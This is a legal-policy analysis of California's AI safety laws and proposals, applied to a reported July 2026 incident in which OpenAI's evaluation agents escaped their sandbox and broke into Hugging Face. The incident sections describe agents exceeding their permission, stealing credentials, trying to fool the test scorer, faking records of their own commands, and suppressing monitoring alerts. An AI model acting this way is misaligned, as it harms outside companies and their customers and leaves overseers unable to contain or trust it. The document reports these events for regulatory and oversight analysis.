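Congress can override state AI laws, and some of its members have tried to. As GovTech reported in 2025, President Trump's spending package included a moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it that July. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened in the order to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws his administration considered onerous.

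Congress has not passed an override since then, and SB 53 remains in force. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that a California law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. The second argument is difficult while there is no federal AI safety statute.

Newsom asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". A federal floor would set minimum duties that states could add to, while a ceiling would stop states from going further. Members of Congress made their own proposals for emergency AI shutdowns in the same week as the GovOps report, according to Bureau of AI. If Congress passed one of these proposals as a ceiling, California could lose its shutdown power before using it.

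Federal agencies also use AI models. A state generally may not regulate the federal government's operations, so an order that cut off a model the military was relying on would invite an immediate lawsuit. SB 1047 partly addressed this by exempting work under federal contracts where the bill's requirements conflicted with the contract's. A shutdown bill would need a similar exemption or a duty to warn federal users first, but an exemption could leave a dangerous model partly running.

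### Shutting down first and going to court later

The government normally has to give a company a hearing before taking its property or stopping its business, but courts have long allowed exceptions in emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court let city inspectors seize and destroy rotten poultry without a hearing because the owner could sue afterwards.

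*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a closer match. The Court upheld a federal law that let officials immediately stop work at a mine that endangered the public. It noted that the law's standards for such orders were specific enough to limit mistakes and that mine operators could quickly ask for relief. California could defend a shutdown power on the same grounds, but only if legislators wrote a clear trigger and a short deadline for review. The lack of thresholds that RAND identified is therefore a legal weakness as well as a practical one. A company that lost hundreds of millions of dollars while waiting three months for a judge would have a strong complaint.

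How courts will rule on free speech is harder to predict. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court treated encryption code as protected speech, but it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, backed that case. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but allowed the government to regulate what the code does. Judges have only begun to consider AI models. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold in May 2025, at that early stage of the case, that a chatbot's output is speech.

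California's best answer is that it would be stopping an agent's actions, such as breaking into a power company, and not its opinions. That answer works well for a runaway agent but less well for a public chatbot that millions of people use to find information and write, since a shutdown would stop those uses along with the dangerous one. If judges treated a shutdown order as a restraint on speech, they might demand the protections that *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) required of film censors, who had to go to court promptly and prove their case. Legislators could build in those protections from the start. They could also tell officials to order a partial shutdown where that would be enough, such as turning off a model's ability to act on other computers while leaving its chat service running.

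### Models that run outside California

Many models run in data centers in other states. Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2024 that SB 1047 was unconstitutional partly because it regulated conduct beyond California's borders. The Supreme Court had weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it ruled that a state law is not invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere. The Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though farmers in other states raised most of the pigs.

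But the pork law applied only to sales in California, while a full shutdown would also cut off a customer in Ohio whose requests go to a server in Texas. California can reply that it would be giving the order to a company based in San Francisco, and that an escaped agent in Texas can attack a hospital in California as easily as a nearby one. A court would probably accept these arguments more readily in a real emergency than in a dispute over routine reports. California would still have little power over a foreign developer with no staff or assets in the state.

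### The people the state would need

Under these proposals, state employees would license IVOs, read incident reports within hours and decide whether a company's explanation was good enough. Becker's bill would also require Cal OES to set research limits four times a year for some of the world's most advanced laboratories. Officials would have to hire people who could earn far more at the companies they oversee.

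Private IVOs could supply much of the expertise, and GovOps relies on them heavily. But leaving the shutdown decision to an IVO would give a private company the power to close another company's business. Officials would also need enough knowledge of their own to choose between IVOs that disagreed during an emergency.

In the report, GovOps suggested a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay their auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, not to paying these officials. A 10 percent surcharge on $50 million in fees would raise $5 million a year, enough for only a small computing cluster. The surcharge might also need a two-thirds vote in each house, because California's constitution treats most charges as taxes unless they pay for a service to the payer or the cost of regulating the payer.

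## The July 2026 OpenAI break-in under each set of rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The incident is also a practical test of SB 1047 and the rules that came after it. But SB 1047 never became law and legislators have not enacted the November recommendations, so conclusions about either rest on their wording, which no court has applied.

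### The attack and how it ended

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. Agents that were stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

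OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, but the people who later ran the company's response did not know how significant this was. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline and tightened its security, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

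The agents were back on the internet a day later. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test so they could fool the scoring program. Some noted in their reasoning that they had no permission to attack an outside company, but carried on.

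Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took login credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the agents also reached five customer datasets. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on other services. The agents injured nobody, and the known damage was far below $500 million.

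Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, when agents were taking control of one of the company's research clusters. The next day OpenAI compared findings with Hugging Face and realized the two companies were probably investigating the same attackers. It told the public on 21 July.

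OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the main research model's family. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. It then found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported milder cases, in which Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described four cases in which a model in a test reached the open internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them, so unlike OpenAI's agents they did not have to break out.

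The table gives the likeliest answers for the OpenAI case.

| Question | SB 1047 | SB 53 | September order | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the rules cover the model? | Probably | Probably | No duties for any model | Probably |
| Did OpenAI need a shutdown system, and who could use it? | Yes; OpenAI | No | No | Yes; OpenAI, or the state in an emergency |
| Would an outsider have checked beforehand? | Perhaps, for compliance | No | No | Yes, an IVO |
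| Was a report due? | Probably, to the Attorney General by 23 July | Probably not | No | Yes, by 22 July, presumably to Cal OES |
| Could the state seek a fine? | Yes, but with difficulty | Only for breaking an SB 53 duty | No | Depends on the bills |

### If Newsom had signed SB 1047

A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. OpenAI called the research model "comparable in scale" to Sol. Both had probably passed SB 1047's training thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, but a court would have needed the actual figures. It would also have needed to know how OpenAI made the research model, because the bill's badly drafted clause on fine-tuned copies might have left it out if OpenAI had built it by cheaply retraining an older covered model.

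SB 1047 also applied to unreleased models, so keeping the research model to itself would not have exempted OpenAI. But the bill's rules on assessing a model, adding safeguards and holding back a dangerous one did not apply to use solely for training or "reasonable evaluation". ExploitGym was an evaluation, so OpenAI could have argued that these rules did not apply in July.

The Attorney General's best answer would have been that this evaluation was not reasonable. OpenAI ran it with the usual safeguards off and restarted it two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI could have replied that nobody can measure a model's full hacking ability with the safeguards on, and that it had fixed the weaknesses it knew about. The word "reasonable" would have meant little if every test qualified, so a judge would probably have looked at how OpenAI ran this one.

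Even if OpenAI had won that argument, the duties the bill imposed before training would still have applied. The cybersecurity duty fits the facts poorly, because the Legislature wrote it to protect models from intruders, and in this case the model itself broke in. But the bill also required developers to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm. That duty had no exception for evaluations. Using a sandbox that could hold the agents and having staff stop a test when agents escaped would both seem to be appropriate measures.

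SB 1047 would also have required OpenAI to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. On 29 July, nine days after it began its response, OpenAI found a version of a model running, which suggests that the company did not know where all its copies were. But the bill let the developer decide whether to order a shutdown, and a company might sensibly stop the dangerous test first and the models later. A full shutdown of GPT-5.6 Sol would have cut off paying customers, although only a few OpenAI staff used the research model.

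A shutdown system could have stopped the July attack only if someone at OpenAI had used it, and the company did not know about the attack until it was over. OpenAI had better chances to shut the agents down on 27 June and 5 July. SB 1047 would have required the company to write down in advance the conditions for a full shutdown. If those conditions had included an escape from a test environment, its staff would have broken the law by letting the agents keep running. But OpenAI could have chosen narrower conditions, such as an attack on a power grid.

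An outside auditor might not have looked in time. The bill would have required a yearly audit from January 2026, and OpenAI trained the research model in May and June. An audit in the spring could have caught a general failure to follow safety procedures, but not a problem that first appeared in a new model a few weeks before the attack. The bill also did not require auditors to test models themselves.

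### Whether SB 1047 required a report

The bill's requirement to report safety incidents within 72 hours had no exception for evaluations either. The break-in fits at least two kinds of incident on the bill's list: a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", and a critical failure of technical controls. The first applies because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face.

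Such an event still had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed a danger without increasing it. The agents were no more capable on 13 July than on 7 July, and they were trying to pass a test. Nothing they did came close to causing mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

The Attorney General could have answered that hundreds of agents with stolen credentials and control of another company's servers are more dangerous than the same agents in a sandbox. The agents edited one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, although the change never reached a working product. Many companies download models and data from Hugging Face, so a successful change to the wrong file could have spread widely. This is the stronger argument because the bill required only an increase in risk, but a judge might have wanted a plausible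 account of how the break-in could have led to a disaster.

If a report was due, the deadline depended on when OpenAI knew enough. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* reports OpenAI's position that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI instead credited its own alert of 19 July and said it had contacted Hugging Face. On either account, OpenAI knew by 20 July, so the report would have been due by 23 July, two days after the company told the public.

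An earlier report would have been more useful. If the 72 hours began when responders found the takeover on 5 July, OpenAI would have had to report by 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet. OpenAI would have objected that a breach inside its own network did not raise the risk of a disaster. Even with a report, the Attorney General could not have ordered the company to stop testing, and would have had three days to persuade a judge to do so before the break-in at Hugging Face.

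To obtain a fine under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to show that a violation caused harm such as property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to the public. Copying private code and data might count as theft, but a late report could not have caused a theft that had already happened. The state would therefore have had to prove that OpenAI carelessly left an unreasonable risk of *critical* harm, and that the same carelessness led to the much smaller harm at Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had a good chance of defeating one of those claims.

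### Under SB 53

SB 53 was in force during the attack, and OpenAI was almost certainly a large frontier developer under that law. The company had to publish a safety framework that dealt with the risk of an internal model getting around oversight, but it did not have to build a shutdown system or let an outsider examine the research model.

Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told legislators that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. That is the natural reading, because nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agents were seeking test answers and scoring code, not the parameters of a frontier model. KQED noted that even a report would have gone only to the state, not to the public.

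The best argument for the opposite view uses SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers. METR found that agents extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts it checked, an agent made the record show a different command from the one it ran. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception should not apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking. Snow gave his view on 10 August, 16 days before METR published these findings.

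Even then, the deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The faking was small in scale, and the agents were trying to trick an automatic scorer into passing them, not to hide from OpenAI's security team. Cal OES therefore probably reached the right answer, though the question is less clear-cut than Snow's statement suggested. If the clause did apply and OpenAI discovered the deception on 20 July, the company had until 4 August to report it.

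Another OpenAI disclosure may fit the clause better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in early October the company said agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI was using those agents rather than testing them, so it could not rely on the exception for evaluations. The state would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk.

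Even without a reportable incident, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million if a company breaks a promise in its published framework. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. Breaking an internal policy violates SB 53 only if the company also put that policy in its framework.

### Under the September order and the November recommendations

Newsom's September order would have made no difference in July, even if he had signed it in June, because it put no duties on OpenAI and so gave the state no violation to punish. A supporter could reply that the order was meant to help with later attacks. It brought forward the rules for approving IVOs and asked for a definition of reportable incidents that would cover another incident like the one at Hugging Face. Both could help, but only if companies volunteer for assessment or legislators act.

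The November recommendations would have changed more. GovOps proposed a tested and certified shutdown system, and a good drill might have revealed the version that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July. The state could also have ordered a shutdown, but probably not in time, because neither it nor OpenAI knew during the attack whose agents were inside Hugging Face. By the time anyone knew, OpenAI was already stopping the tests, so officials could hardly have found that it would not deal with the danger.

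An order might also have been justified on two other dates. If the wider definition of an incident had covered the takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July, a report would have been due within 48 hours, by 7 July, when the company restarted its tests. Officials who doubted its repairs could have told it to keep the research model off. They might also have stepped in after 20 July, arguing that a company still finding stray copies a week later could not contain the danger by itself. In both cases, officials would have had to judge OpenAI's network better than its own engineers had, within hours or days.

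IVOs would have tested the research model during training, which no other set of rules required. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to this model, it found increasingly frequent attempts to probe the surrounding systems and search for hidden files, and concluded that training had rewarded some of this behavior. An IVO that saw the same records in June could have raised the alarm.

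METR's investigation suggests how hard that would be. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents. The agents were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates the review could cover and had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, and said the company had been very forthcoming. But METR acknowledged that some of its editorial decisions were influenced by worry that it would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. An IVO with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about that.

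A 48-hour deadline from 20 July would have expired on 22 July, a day after OpenAI's announcement, so the state would have learned little new about this attack from faster reporting. It could have learned much more about other incidents. OpenAI has acknowledged to state investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those cases, Xinhua reported. Many of the undisclosed cases may have been trivial, but the state cannot tell which ones without reports.

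### What the Attorney General's suit relies on

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a whole community shares. Neither law depends on how much computation went into a model or requires $500 million in damage. SB 1047 was not available, and the case relied little on SB 53.

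As part of its unfair competition claim, the state alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested dangerous models in secure, constantly monitored environments, when it knew or should have known that this was untrue. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and points to signs that OpenAI missed in the preceding weeks. OpenAI's own chronology gives this some support. But a company can be wrong about its security without having misled anyone, so to win, the state will have to connect particular statements to particular failures.

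The nuisance claim is more ambitious. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and cites other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including into foreign government databases that hold health information. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court made three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, because they or their predecessors had promoted it while knowing its dangers. Lead paint stays in a home, but OpenAI can say that it has already ended any nuisance by locking away the research model and rebuilding its test environment. The state replies that the company is still testing more capable models.

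The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both, the maximum would be $400,000. It might instead count the people OpenAI misled. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people who heard the false claims. A million misled customers would raise the maximum to $5 billion, though judges can set a much lower sum for each violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

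The court orders may matter more than the money. A judge who found for the state could require OpenAI to change how it contains and monitors its tests, which is close to what SB 1047 would have let a judge do. But SB 1047 would have given the state more information, and sooner. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and he complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, such as blog posts, and redacted messages. SB 1047 would have entitled him to the company's full safety protocol and audit report on request before any attack, and to the incident report as well.

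OpenAI says that it has cooperated and published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic's disclosures support that claim somewhat. They don't excuse carelessness, but they could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. Other states are also looking at the company. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that Alabama had opened an investigation in August. Even if California wins, the court's orders will bind only OpenAI, and its competitors will be free to keep testing their models as before.
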